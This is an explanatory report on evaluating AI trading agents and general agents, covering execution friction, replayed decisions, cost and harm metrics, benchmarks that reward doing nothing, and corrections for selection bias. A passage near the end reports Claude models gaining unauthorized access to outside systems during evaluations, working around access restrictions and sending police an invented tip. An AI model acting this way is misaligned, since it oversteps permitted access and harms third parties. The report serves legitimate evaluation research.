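*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) introduces TradeArena, a testbed with a simulator that can delay, reject or partly fill orders. The simulator records every step from the agent's observations to the resulting trades. One experiment used a fixed trading rule instead of a language model, so the rule could not vary at random between runs. On artificial prices, the rule returned 48.6% with ideal execution and 42.3% with realistic execution.

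The gap was much wider on real prices of Bitcoin, Ethereum and the S&P 500 index from 2021 to 2026. The rule returned 96.5% with ideal execution and 13.6% with realistic execution, which included 62 rejected orders. Buying and holding returned 14.3% with realistic execution, which included 68 rejected orders. Xue did not test buying and holding with ideal execution, so the results do not show whether the rule would have beaten it without friction. The results also cover only one period.

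If friction lowered every agent's score by the same amount, a tester could still use an idealized backtest to choose the best one. In the ranking experiment, Xue therefore compared twelve trading policies under six execution settings. Five policies took their signals from language models, and seven were standard rules such as buying recent winners. Every policy made 12 decisions on each of ten artificial price paths for each of three market types, which were calm, volatile and prone to sudden jumps. This gave 2,160 runs. Xue used another 302 to check how much the language models' answers varied, bringing the total to 2,462.

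The near-ideal setting fills every order immediately and in full, and charges only the base slippage and commission. The default setting adds a one-period delay, a cap of 5% of volume, price impact and the volatility charge. Of the other four settings, one widens the spread, one lengthens the delay, one tightens the cap, and one does all three and doubles the price impact.

Xue ranked the policies by Sharpe ratio and measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Between the near-ideal and default settings, τ was 0.82 in calm markets, where 6 of the 66 pairs of policies switched order, and 0.21 in volatile markets, where 26 did. The table shows seven of the policies in volatile markets.

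| Policy | Sharpe ratio, near-ideal | Rank | Sharpe ratio, default | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk parity (holds less of volatile assets) | 11.07 | 1 | 8.69 | 6 |
| Buy and hold | 10.95 | 2 | 9.46 | 3 |
| Momentum | 10.90 | 3 | 8.26 | 9 |
| GLM-5 | 9.22 | 6 | 9.59 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.02 | 8 | 9.22 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.19 | 9 | 9.51 | 2 |
| Mean reversion (buys recent losers) | 3.72 | 12 | 3.30 | 12 |

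All five language models rose in the ranking once trading had realistic frictions, by two to seven places. They traded slightly less often than the standard rules, which may have helped, but the difference was small. The order at the top is also very uncertain. Under the default setting, the 95% interval for GLM-5 runs from 7.8 to 11.5, and the one for buying and holding from 7.5 to 11.6. (The ratios are far higher than any real investor could expect because each comes from only 12 returns.)

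The contrast between volatile and calm markets is also uncertain, because the 95% intervals for τ overlap slightly: 0.00 to 0.52 in volatile markets and 0.48 to 0.94 in calm ones. The volatile-market figure of 0.21 also comes from a test with only two assets. When 11 of the policies were tested in volatile markets, τ was 0.24 with two assets and 0.85 with ten. Execution can therefore reorder a leaderboard when the test is short and the leaders are close, but 0.21 is a poor guide to how much it does so in general.

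The choice of score also affected τ, which rose from 0.21 to 0.70 in volatile markets when Xue ranked the policies by total return instead of the Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio is based on only 12 returns here, so delaying a purchase by one period can noticeably change their standard deviation, and therefore the ratio, without changing the final balance much.

Harsher settings did not always change the ranking more. In volatile markets, τ was 0.52 for the setting that combined all the frictions, higher than for the default. The size of the change depends on how differently a friction affects the policies. A tester cannot fix the ranking afterwards by subtracting each policy's estimated costs, because a policy's own slippage and share of filled orders explained less than 2% of the variation in how far it moved in the ranking. Xue recommends rerunning every policy under at least one plausible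 alternative setting.

### Replaying recorded decisions

Rerunning a language-model agent with different simulated fills can also change its decisions. The model may respond differently even to an identical prompt. Different fills also change the account balance it is given, which may alter its later trades.

In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (Xue, 2026), five language models traded for 24 days on artificial prices, under near-ideal and stressed execution. The two runs in each of the 450 pairs had the same prices and initial prompt, but the model made the same series of decisions in only 19.8% of the pairs. In 61% of the other pairs, the model's first answer was already different, before execution could have had any effect. A simple comparison of the two sets of runs therefore doesn't isolate the effect of execution.

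Fixed-response replay removes this problem. The tester saves all of the model's answers from a run, then feeds them in the same order through both versions of the simulator. The model is not called again, so only the execution differs. Let Y(o, d) be the average return when decisions recorded under setting o pass through setting d, where N is near-ideal and S is stressed. The effect of execution, averaged over the two sets of recordings, is

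½ × [Y(N, S) − Y(N, N)] + ½ × [Y(S, S) − Y(S, N)] = −0.0170.

Stressed execution thus lowered the return by 1.70 percentage points (95% interval 1.17 to 2.30), about a tenth of the 16.4% that the agents earned with near-ideal execution. The simple comparison, Y(S, S) − Y(N, N), gives a loss of only 1.35 points because the decisions recorded under stressed execution earned 0.35 points more on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The corresponding difference in the Sharpe ratio was 0.81, which is too large for chance alone, but Xue cannot tell whether the models adapted to the frictions or the provider's service changed between the runs.

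The replay does not let the agent adapt. If a purchase does not fill, a real agent can try again, choose another stock or trade less often, but the replayed agent carries on as if the purchase had gone through. The 1.70 points therefore measure the effect of execution on a fixed set of decisions. An agent that could respond might lose less, or more if it responded badly.

The ranking experiment included a similar check on nine of its policies in volatile markets. When the simulator took the decisions they had made under the near-ideal setting and replayed them under the default setting, τ with the near-ideal ranking was 0.56, so execution alone was enough to reorder the policies. When the policies decided afresh under the default setting, τ was 0.44. This further drop may come from adaptation, from random variation in the models' answers, or from both.

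### Agents that barely trade

An agent that never trades has no slippage, so its score is the same under any execution setting. In the replay study, DeepSeek V4 Pro held only cash in 358 of its 360 replays, although it had traded in the ranking experiment. It accounted for all 89 pairs in which a model repeated its decisions. The other four models never repeated theirs in 360 pairs, so the overall repeat rate of 19.8% overstates the consistency of agents that trade.

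The inactive model also made the rankings look stable. Prices rose over the 24 days in every market, so an account that stayed in cash nearly always came last. Five models form ten pairs, and four of those pairs stay in the same order if one model is always last. Even if friction shuffled the other four models at random, τ would average 0.4. The measured τ was 1.0 in five of six comparisons and 0.8 in the sixth. But when Xue resampled the ten price paths, the two complete rankings matched in only 26% to 76% of samples.

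In a falling market, the same inactivity would probably have put the model first. Xue recommends reporting both how much each agent trades and how well its score withstands friction.

### A simulator that charged almost no spread

A simulator can include slippage and still charge far too little for it. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on trading options, which are contracts to buy or sell a stock at a set price by a certain date. In one task, the agents traded S&P 500 fund options that expired the same day. The simulator was meant to imitate a real broker, but nobody had compared its charges with market data.

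Luo and colleagues matched 18,890 of the agents' 18,904 trades to actual bids and asks. The simulator had charged no slippage on 73.4% of the matched trades and had moved the price by $0.0001 on the rest. The median half-spread was $0.0050, about 50 times that amount.

They then charged each recorded trade half the quoted spread. The table shows the average daily return for the three models that had made money and for all eight models together.

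| Model | Trades per day | Original return | After half the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.6 | +0.141% | −0.159% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 14.7 | +0.141% | +0.010% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20.3 | +0.107% | −0.066% |
| All eight models | 23.1 | −0.199% | −0.417% |

GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M3 had tied for first place, but GPT-OSS-120B traded more than twice as often and fell to third after the correction. Across the eight models, the number of trades correlated with the added cost at 0.84, so the original simulator had favored the most active agents. The correction does not prove that the agents lose money, because the 95% interval for the overall return runs from −0.95% to +0.17%. The original returns were similarly uncertain.

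Half the spread is a reasonable charge here because the orders were small. The median order was for one contract, and in 99.75% of trades the market displayed enough contracts to fill the whole order, so price impact was probably negligible. Like the replay, the correction keeps the agents' decisions fixed, although an agent that could see the spread might have traded less.

### When simulated costs are too high

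Overestimating trading costs is also common. In *Trading Costs* (2018), Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz examined $1.7 trillion of real trades in 21 countries over 19 years and found that costs were about a tenth of what earlier studies had suggested. The trades came from AQR, an investment firm where all three worked.

*Trading Cost Truths* (Swedroe, 2018) reports that AQR's trades completed within a day had an average price impact of just under 9 basis points and a median of just over 6. Weighted by value, the average was about 15, since the largest trades cost the most. At 9 basis points, a $100,000 order costs $90, compared with $345 for the cheaper order in the worked example. The average spread was 21 basis points, but AQR rarely paid even half of it. Its software split large orders into small ones of random size and usually offered to buy at the bid or below and waited for a seller to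 accept.

Some earlier estimates were too high because they used linear models of price impact. Frazzini and colleagues, in a passage quoted in Alpha Architect's *the best research paper ever written on trading costs*, name three studies whose linear models imply costs about ten times as high as their own. They found that impact rises more slowly as orders get larger, in line with the square-root rule. Their model also estimated that an S&P 500 index fund has a yearly trading cost of 4.81 basis points, almost exactly the cost they calculated from the returns of Vanguard's fund.

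Overestimating trading costs can lead investors to reject strategies that would have worked. *Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz, 2012), an early draft with data up to 2011, concluded that investors could put more than ten times as much money into several well-known strategies as earlier research had implied. The same error in a test of trading agents would make the agents look worse than they are, especially those that trade often or in large amounts.

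AQR's low costs depend on patience. Its average order took slightly less than a day to complete, and Frazzini and colleagues excluded trades based on signals that last a day or less. Leinweber had also found that patient trading reduces costs, in a study of 13,651 purchases by a US pension fund in 1991. But a buyer who waits at the bid risks not getting the shares, and is most likely to miss stocks that rise immediately. The implementation shortfall includes these missed gains as opportunity cost.

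Luo and colleagues' charge of half the spread suits an agent trading options that expire the same afternoon much better than AQR's costs do, because the agent cannot wait a day for a better price. The same charge would probably be too high for a fund that rebalances once a month, as long as the backtest also accounts for orders that never fill.

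## Tests in which actions cost nothing

Slippage reduces a trading account's balance, so a good simulator can record it. Most agent tests don't track a comparable balance. They count finished tasks, even though an agent can finish the same task at very different costs.

A pass rate can leave out failed attempts, unnecessary steps, harm to things outside the task, and changes that nobody can undo. Suppose a hotel guest asks an agent to move a booking from Friday to Saturday, and the grader checks only the new date. An agent that moves the booking gets full marks even if it also sent the reservation system three requests that failed, read forty pages of hotel policy when two would have been enough, changed someone else's room by mistake, or emailed the guest's card number to a stranger.

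### What a reset hides

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes according to what it takes to undo them.

| Class | Example | Undoing it in real use |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Reading a file | Nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Creating a file | Delete it, usually at little cost |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket | Cancel it and pay a fee |
| Irreversible | Settling a payment | Impossible |

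Resetting the environment between test runs undoes every action for free, including actions a user could not undo. If an agent buys a ticket, the reset cancels the purchase without a fee and returns the money to the account before the next run.

Before each reset, the harness can record side effects by comparing the environment with its starting state and listing every change the task did not call for. *CFAgentBench* checks for forbidden changes in much the same way.

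### One success in five tries, or five in five

If an agent solves a task with probability p on each of k independent tries, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, usually called pass@k, and every time with probability pᵏ, or pass^k. At 60% per try, an agent given five tries has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once and an 8% chance of succeeding all five times.

As in the earlier three-trial example, the higher figure suits users who can check each attempt and keep one that works, and the lower figure suits users who need every result to be right. An agent that stops at its first success makes an average of (1 − 0.4⁵) / 0.6, or about 1.65, of the five attempts. When every result must be right, a later success does not undo the harm from an earlier failure.

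In practice, the chance of success p varies between tasks because some are harder than others. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them, always solved 10 and sometimes solved 35. Its average success rate was 19.5%.

| Result over eight runs | Formula with p = 19.5% | Observed |
|---|---|---|
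| Solved at least once | 82% | 35% |
| Solved every time | 0.0002% | 8% |

Putting an average pass rate into the formulas overstates the benefit of retries and understates the agent's consistency. To measure either one, testers should run each task several times and count the successes.

Two models with almost the same single-try success rate can differ greatly in consistency. *DetourBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents search through linked records, includes an experiment with 40 problems and three tries at each. In one version of the problems, DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in 38% of tries but solved only 8% of the problems all three times, while Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 42% of tries and solved 40% of the problems all three times. DeepSeek must therefore have solved more than half of the problems at least once, and Claude fewer than half. On these problems, DeepSeek is the better choice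 for someone who can retry and recognize a correct answer, and Claude is better for someone who needs the answer to be right every time.

Models are also inconsistent on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, grouped into families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but got all four answers in a family right only 85.8% of the time on average. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all four would be right 89% of the time, so independent errors account for most of the drop.

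Kelly and colleagues also calculated the gap between how often a model got at least one of the four answers in a family right and how often it got all four right. The gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the 18 models. The test uses questions rather than agent tasks, so a wrong answer does no damage. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which agents also need when they work from screenshots.

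### Counting unnecessary steps

To say how many steps were unnecessary, a tester needs to know how many the task required. A sample solution shows only that a task is possible, since a shorter one may exist. *DetourBench* solves this problem by making each task a finite network of records and actions, in which opening one record may reveal others. A program searches the whole network for L, the smallest number of accesses that leads to success. If an agent succeeds with C accesses, its attainment is

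attainment = L / C.

Five models attempted each of 25 longer tasks three times. The tasks involved software, banking, customs and other records.

| Model | Success rate | Attainment when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 0.890 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3% | 0.803 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 60.0% | 0.806 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.7% | 0.836 |

GLM-5.2 succeeded least often but took more direct routes than DeepSeek or Qwen. Its routes were also more direct than theirs on the 13 tasks that all five models solved, so the difference is not simply due to GLM-5.2 succeeding on easier tasks.

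Every model solved the same eight of the 25 tasks on every try, so pass rates cannot distinguish the models on those tasks. One of them, a check of a program's software dependencies, requires at least 15 accesses. Claude used 17.0 on average and GLM 21.7. Neither model repeated an access or made an invalid one. GLM's extra accesses went to irrelevant records, so a test that counts only repeated or failed requests would have missed them. The benchmark's designers kept many tasks because the models performed differently on them, so eight in 25 is not an estimate of how often pass rates fail to distinguish models in ordinary work.

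L is a demanding standard because the search program starts with the right record already identified among several similar ones. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, bases its standard on human players instead. According to *VISTA* (2026), the baseline for each level is the upper-median number of actions among first-time players who completed it. That count includes the exploring that a newcomer has to do.

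A limit on steps can also make a score too low. *DetourBench* stops an agent once it has used 1.5 times the minimum number of accesses. Of the 99 failed runs, 95 reached this limit, and half of those ended within three accesses of success. The pass rates probably understate how useful these agents would be to a user who wouldn't mind a few more accesses.

The remaining four failures all count as zero in a pass rate, but they were very different. Two agents gave up, at least one of them with only one required access left. In the other two runs, Qwen committed to a wrong choice that the task did not allow it to reverse.

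### Steps with different prices

*DetourBench* charges the same for every access, but real services charge different amounts. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) gave agents travel-planning tasks and a list of tools with prices. A single-step tool costs between 15 and 25 units. Other tools combine several steps and cost slightly more or less than the separate tools would in total. The agent has to find the cheapest combination that completes the task.

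| Model | Task completed, 5 steps | Cheapest path, 5 steps | Task completed, 8 steps | Cheapest path, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 95.5% | 91.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 83.7% | 91.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.6% | 33.6% | 88.8% | 6.3% |

The second column can exceed the first because an agent can follow the cheapest path and still give a wrong final answer. On longer tasks, these 2025 models finished about as often but found the cheapest path much less often. In the hardest setting, when prices changed without notice partway through a task, GPT-5 followed the cheapest path in only 34.9% of cases.

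The amount a model overspends is a better measure for users than how often it finds the cheapest path, which exaggerates the practical loss. On the five-step tasks, Qwen3-32B found the cheapest path only a third of the time but overspent by an average of just 0.11 units. GPT-4o found it 13.7% of the time and overspent by 1.2 units. Models also found the cheapest path more often when the differences in price were larger.

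### A net-value measure

A tester can combine success, costs and harm in one figure:

net value = pV − C − hH,

where p is the probability of success, V is the value of a completed task, C is the average cost of the agent's actions, h is the probability of harm and H is the size of that harm. C includes failed attempts, and it can include the computing cost per task discussed earlier. An irreversible action belongs in H at its full cost, and a compensable one at the cost of putting it right.

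Suppose a completed task is worth 100, a harmful mistake costs 1,000 and the actions themselves cost nothing. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and causes harm on 5% has an average net value of 80 − 50 = 30 per task. An agent that succeeds on 70% and causes harm on 0.5% has an average of 70 − 5 = 65. The first agent's pass rate is ten percentage points higher, but its net value is less than half that of the second.

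The formula also shows when retrying makes sense. If the 80% agent retries once after a failure, with the same chances of success and harm, its success rate rises to 96%. The retry happens 20% of the time and is worth 30, so it adds 6 to the net value. But if a harmful mistake costs 2,000, each try is worth −20, so retrying lowers the net value by another 4 even though the success rate still rises to 96%.

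Rare harm takes many runs to measure. If an agent does no harm in n independent runs, its true harm rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. The 70% agent in the example stays ahead as long as its harm rate is under 4%, which 75 harmless runs would show. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.5% would take about 600 harmless runs.

### Who sets the values

The example depends on a harmful mistake costing ten times as much as a completed task is worth. The two agents are equally good when

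(0.80 − 0.70) × V = (0.05 − 0.005) × H,

or when H is about 2.2 times V. Below that ratio, the agent with the higher success rate is the better choice. An agent that drafts text for someone to review may be well below it, and one that makes payments well above.

The people who will use the agent usually know V best, but they may have little reason to set H high enough if the harm falls on someone else, such as the other hotel guest. A developer that sets H for its own product has the same problem. A test report should therefore give p, C and h separately, along with the ratio of H to V at which the ranking changes.

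*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates harm more systematically. It assigns each tool a severity based on properties such as whether it can change data or transfer money, then adjusts this for the number of records or the amount of money involved. To calculate a task's expected harm, it multiplies the probability that each action is wrong by the consequence if it is, then adds the results. This calculation holds even if the errors are related.

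A simulation of tasks with 20 actions each used this measure. It compared rules for choosing which actions to check, with every rule using the same amount of computation. The last column of the table applies the net-value formula to the results and shows where each rule ranks first.

| Actions checked first | Tasks without errors | Tasks with serious harm | Best of the four when H / V is |
|---|---|---|---|
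| Most likely to be wrong | 48.79% | 14.75% | below 0.23 |
| Chosen by CASEL, which also weighs the cost of checking | 47.01% | 7.02% | 0.23 to 0.63 |
| Highest probability times consequence | 46.26% | 5.82% | 0.63 to 1.89 |
| Most serious consequence | 43.54% | 4.38% | above 1.89 |

Each of the four rules is the best for some value of harm. The calculation leaves out the time people would spend approving actions, at 1.4 to 2.8 approvals per task. Including that time would favor the first two rules. The simulation also assumes how well each kind of check works, so it shows how sensitive a ranking can be but does not predict how real agents would perform.

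### Guessing instead of asking

A pass rate penalizes a harmful action no more than a failure to act, so an agent that lacks information can only gain by guessing. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives an example from AgentBench, a benchmark that grades database tasks by comparing the final table with the correct one. An agent that guesses a record's number and happens to be right gets the same score as one that checked it first. The paper also cites a finding by other researchers that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card number.

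One study tested software that sits between the model and its tools and blocks an action if the agent lacks a required input, a confirmed fact or the user's permission. The test had 144 scenarios and used seven families of models. The software blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, and the agents remained usable in 75% to 92% of scenarios in which the user had authorized the action.

The software could be worth using even at the lower figures. If it preserved 75% of the successes of the 80% agent above and prevented 87.5% of the agent's harm, the agent's net value would rise from 30 to about 54, while its pass rate would fall from 80% to 60%. These rates come from a preliminary test and may not carry over to other work.

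### How doing nothing passed 38% of tasks

Some tests reward inaction. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated customers, and the airline tasks include requests that the agent should refuse because the rules forbid them, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The benchmark's grader compares the final database with the correct one and looks for certain text in the agent's replies. When the agent should refuse, the correct database is the one the task started with, so an agent that does nothing passes the database check.

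Zhu and colleagues, whose checklist for agent benchmarks was discussed earlier, tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It left every database unchanged and passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The agent with empty responses had not read the ticket rules, and a real customer would have received no answer.

The net-value formula does not correct this error. With V at 100, the empty agent would have a net value of 38 and do no harm, so it would rank above the agent with 80% success and 5% harm. A tester has to report how much an agent does as well as how much damage it causes, as with the trading model that stayed in cash.

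*AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary by the same researchers, invites others to contribute fixes but does not report a repair to τ-bench. Scores from the affected version should be reported alongside the do-nothing score. One possible repair is to pair each forbidden request with a similar one that the rules allow, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing would then score zero.

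### Users and defenders who do not react

People who deal with an agent may lose patience, misunderstand it or try to stop it. If a simulated user answers every question and never leaves, the agent is not penalized for asking ten questions when two would have been enough. A real customer might hang up after the fifth, so the test overstates how many customers the agent would help.

Simulated users can also be unrealistically attentive. *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people listened to short passages and answered questions about them immediately afterwards. They got 46.7% of the questions exactly right, and restating the information raised their accuracy by 10.6 points. A simulated user with perfect recall would give an agent no reason to repeat anything, and might penalize it for the extra turns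 if it did. The experiment measured memory, so it does not show how much impatience would change an agent's score.

A more flexible simulation does not always change the result. *LUDIUS* (2026) tests robots in homes with simulated residents. In runs with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, 84% of the residents' reactions came from a script, a language model wrote another 10%, and the residents stayed silent in the rest. The newly written replies changed whether a run passed or failed in only 6 of 1,500 runs, though real residents might have reacted differently.

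Cybersecurity exercises often have no human defenders. Nobody investigates an alarm or cuts off the agent's access, so an agent can make many conspicuous mistakes and still reach its goal. Its score is a ceiling, measured without resistance, and may be a poor guide to how it would do against an organization that monitors its systems. The exercise could also underestimate an agent's ability to avoid attention, because the agent has no reason to try.

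### When test actions reach real people

Testers can reset only the systems that the test controls. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. As is standard in such evaluations, they ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's released models.

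Anthropic found three of the four cases in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in transcripts that search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

In October 2026, a second report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, described less serious actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In some cases, Claude submitted sensitive forms that it should not have. In others, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

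Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case involving the Philadelphia police. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July, it came to a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted an invented tip through the page's form.

Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, log in to websites, give out personal details or send destructive input. However, it had not forbidden submitting forms in general, according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

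Restarting the browser would not have withdrawn the tip, and a pass rate for the invented tasks would not have included the time the police spent on it. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This makes the tests less like ordinary web use, but it prevents the agents' mistakes from affecting people who never agreed to take part.

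## Correcting a score for the number of attempts behind it

If a developer runs 20 versions of an agent on a benchmark and publishes only the best score, that score is probably too high, even if no run had the faults described so far. An investor who backtests many strategies and keeps the most profitable one makes the same error, known as selection bias. This differs from giving an agent several tries at one task, because the developer or investor is choosing between whole agents or strategies.

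Sun and Lyuu (2022) demonstrate the problem in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, using prices that nobody can predict. They generated 800 days of a random walk, in which each day's price change is a random draw with an average of zero. On the first 400 days, they tried every combination of four settings of a simple rule: when in the month to enter the market, how long to stay, how large a loss to accept, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best combination had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.62. On the other 400 days its ratio was −1.02, and its average ratio over 2,000 further random walks was close to zero. The settings had fit a coincidence in the first 400 days, such as prices that happened to rise between the 12th and the 17th of most months.

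### How much luck the best result contains

A measured score is the true value plus some error, and the highest of many scores usually has a large positive error. Suppose N strategies are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of s. The highest score then exceeds the true value by an average of about s × K(N), where

K(N) = (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e)).

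Φ⁻¹(x) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability x, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577) and e is about 2.718. K is 1.19 for 5 strategies, 1.90 for 20, 2.53 for 100 and 3.86 for 10,000. The first few attempts therefore add the most luck. (The formula is slightly too high when N is small.)

An annual Sharpe ratio measured over y years has a standard error of roughly 1/√y, so the best of N worthless strategies will have a ratio of about K(N)/√y. Bailey and colleagues used this to define a minimum backtest length. To keep the expected best ratio from luck alone below a target SR*, the backtest needs at least

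y = (K(N) / SR*)² years.

For a target of 1, this is about 5 years for 45 strategies and 6.4 years for 100. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2013) cites the result that seven trials are enough to produce a two-year backtest with a ratio of about 1 from strategies that earn nothing.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The minimum backtest length is a rule for planning a search. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, gave a way to judge the winner afterwards. They first calculate a bar, the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

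SR₀ = √V × K(N),

where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the N trials. The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) compares the winner with this bar:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + ((g₄ − 1)/4) × SR²) ).

SR is the winner's ratio per period (monthly if the returns are monthly), and SR₀ must be in the same units. T is the number of returns. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

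The other two symbols correct for returns that are not normally distributed. Skewness, g₃, is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. Kurtosis, g₄, is 3 for normal returns and higher when extreme returns are more common (fat tails). A strategy that earns a little in most months and occasionally loses a lot has both negative skewness and fat tails. Its Sharpe ratio is less reliable than it looks, because the sample may include too few of the bad months. Both features increase the denominator, so if the winner's Sharpe ratio is above the bar, its DSR falls toward 0.5.

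Suppose the best of 20 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 60 months, and the 20 ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. The threshold SR₀ is 0.5 × 1.90 = 0.95. In monthly units, SR is 0.433 and SR₀ is 0.274.

| Assumption | DSR |
|---|---|
| One strategy tried, normal returns | 0.999 |
| Best of 20, normal returns | 0.88 |
| Best of 20, skewness of −1 and kurtosis of 6 | 0.83 |

Researchers usually require a DSR of at least 0.95, so this strategy fails once the other 19 attempts are counted, although it would have passed if it had been the only one tried. A DSR of 0.88 means that a strategy whose true ratio equals the bar would score below 1.5 about 88% of the time. It does not mean that this strategy has an 88% chance of being good.

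### The haircut

Many investors simply halve the Sharpe ratio of a backtest. Harvey and Liu replace this rule of thumb with a calculated discount, or haircut. They start with the p-value of a single test, p₁, which is the chance of a ratio at least this far from zero if the strategy earns nothing on average. The chance that at least one of N independent, worthless strategies does this well is

p_N = 1 − (1 − p₁)ᴺ.

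They then find the lower Sharpe ratio that would have a p-value of p_N in a single test. For example, a ratio of 0.75 over 20 years of monthly returns has a p-value of 0.0008. Adjusting for 200 tests raises the p-value to 0.15, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.32, a haircut of nearly 60%.

They also applied the method to three well-known strategies, before trading costs.

| Strategy | Original ratio | After 10 tests | After 100 tests |
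|---|---|---|---|
| Buy stocks that are cheap relative to earnings | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Buy recent winners | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Buy low-risk stocks, sell high-risk ones | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

With 100 tests, the haircut is 62% for the first strategy and 9% for the third. Halving every ratio would cut weak results too little and strong ones too much.

The right correction also depends on which mistakes matter. In one of Harvey and Liu's examples, six strategies have p-values from 0.005 to 0.06, and five pass the usual 5% threshold without correction. The Bonferroni method limits the chance of even one false discovery by multiplying every p-value by the number of tests, and only one strategy still passes. Four pass under a method that limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. Harvey and Liu prefer this more lenient method for investing, where a single bad strategy is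 rarely a catastrophe.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another approach is to test the selection procedure itself. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, do this by repeatedly choosing a winner on half the data and checking it on the other half:

1. Put the returns of all N strategies in a table, with one row per period and one column per strategy.
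2. Cut the rows into an even number of consecutive blocks, such as 16.
3. Choose half the blocks as the selection data and leave the rest as the check data. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each split, find the strategy with the best ratio on the selection data and calculate its relative rank ω on the check data, from near 0 for the worst to near 1 for the best.
5. Calculate λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)), which is negative if the winner ranks in the lower half.

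The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less. If it is around 50% or higher, leading on one half of the data is a poor predictor of performance on the other.

The four methods measure different things. PBO, for example, measures only relative performance. If 99 strategies lose heavily and one breaks even, that one will keep ranking first and PBO will be close to zero, although nobody should invest in it.

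| Method | Question | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum backtest length | How much data keeps luck alone from reaching a given ratio? | Number of trials |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | Is the winner better than the luckiest of N worthless strategies? | Ratios of all trials, returns of the winner |
| Haircut | Which ratio from a single test would be equally convincing? | Winner's ratio, number of trials, length of data |
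| PBO | Does the procedure tend to choose strategies that later rank below the median? | Returns of all trials |

### The same correction for pass rates

For an agent benchmark, the pass rate takes the place of the Sharpe ratio. Suppose a developer tests 20 configurations, meaning combinations of model, prompt, tools and settings, on 89 tasks. Each has a true pass rate of 60%. The standard error of one measured rate is

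√(0.6 × 0.4 / 89) = 5.2 percentage points.

If the errors are independent, the best configuration gains 1.90 × 5.2 = 9.9 points by luck, and the developer reports a pass rate of about 70%. The table shows the expected gain for other numbers of configurations and tasks.

| Configurations tried | 89 tasks | 350 tasks | 960 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.2 points | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 9.9 points | 5.0 points | 3.0 points |
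| 100 | 13.1 points | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |

The effect of luck on a score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing it from 9.9 points to 3 takes nearly eleven times as many tasks.

These figures are too high for most real comparisons, because the configurations attempt the same tasks. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy tasks, all 20 scores rise together, and this doesn't help any one of them to win. With a correlation of ρ between every pair of scores, the expected gain is

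√(1 − ρ) × s × K(N).

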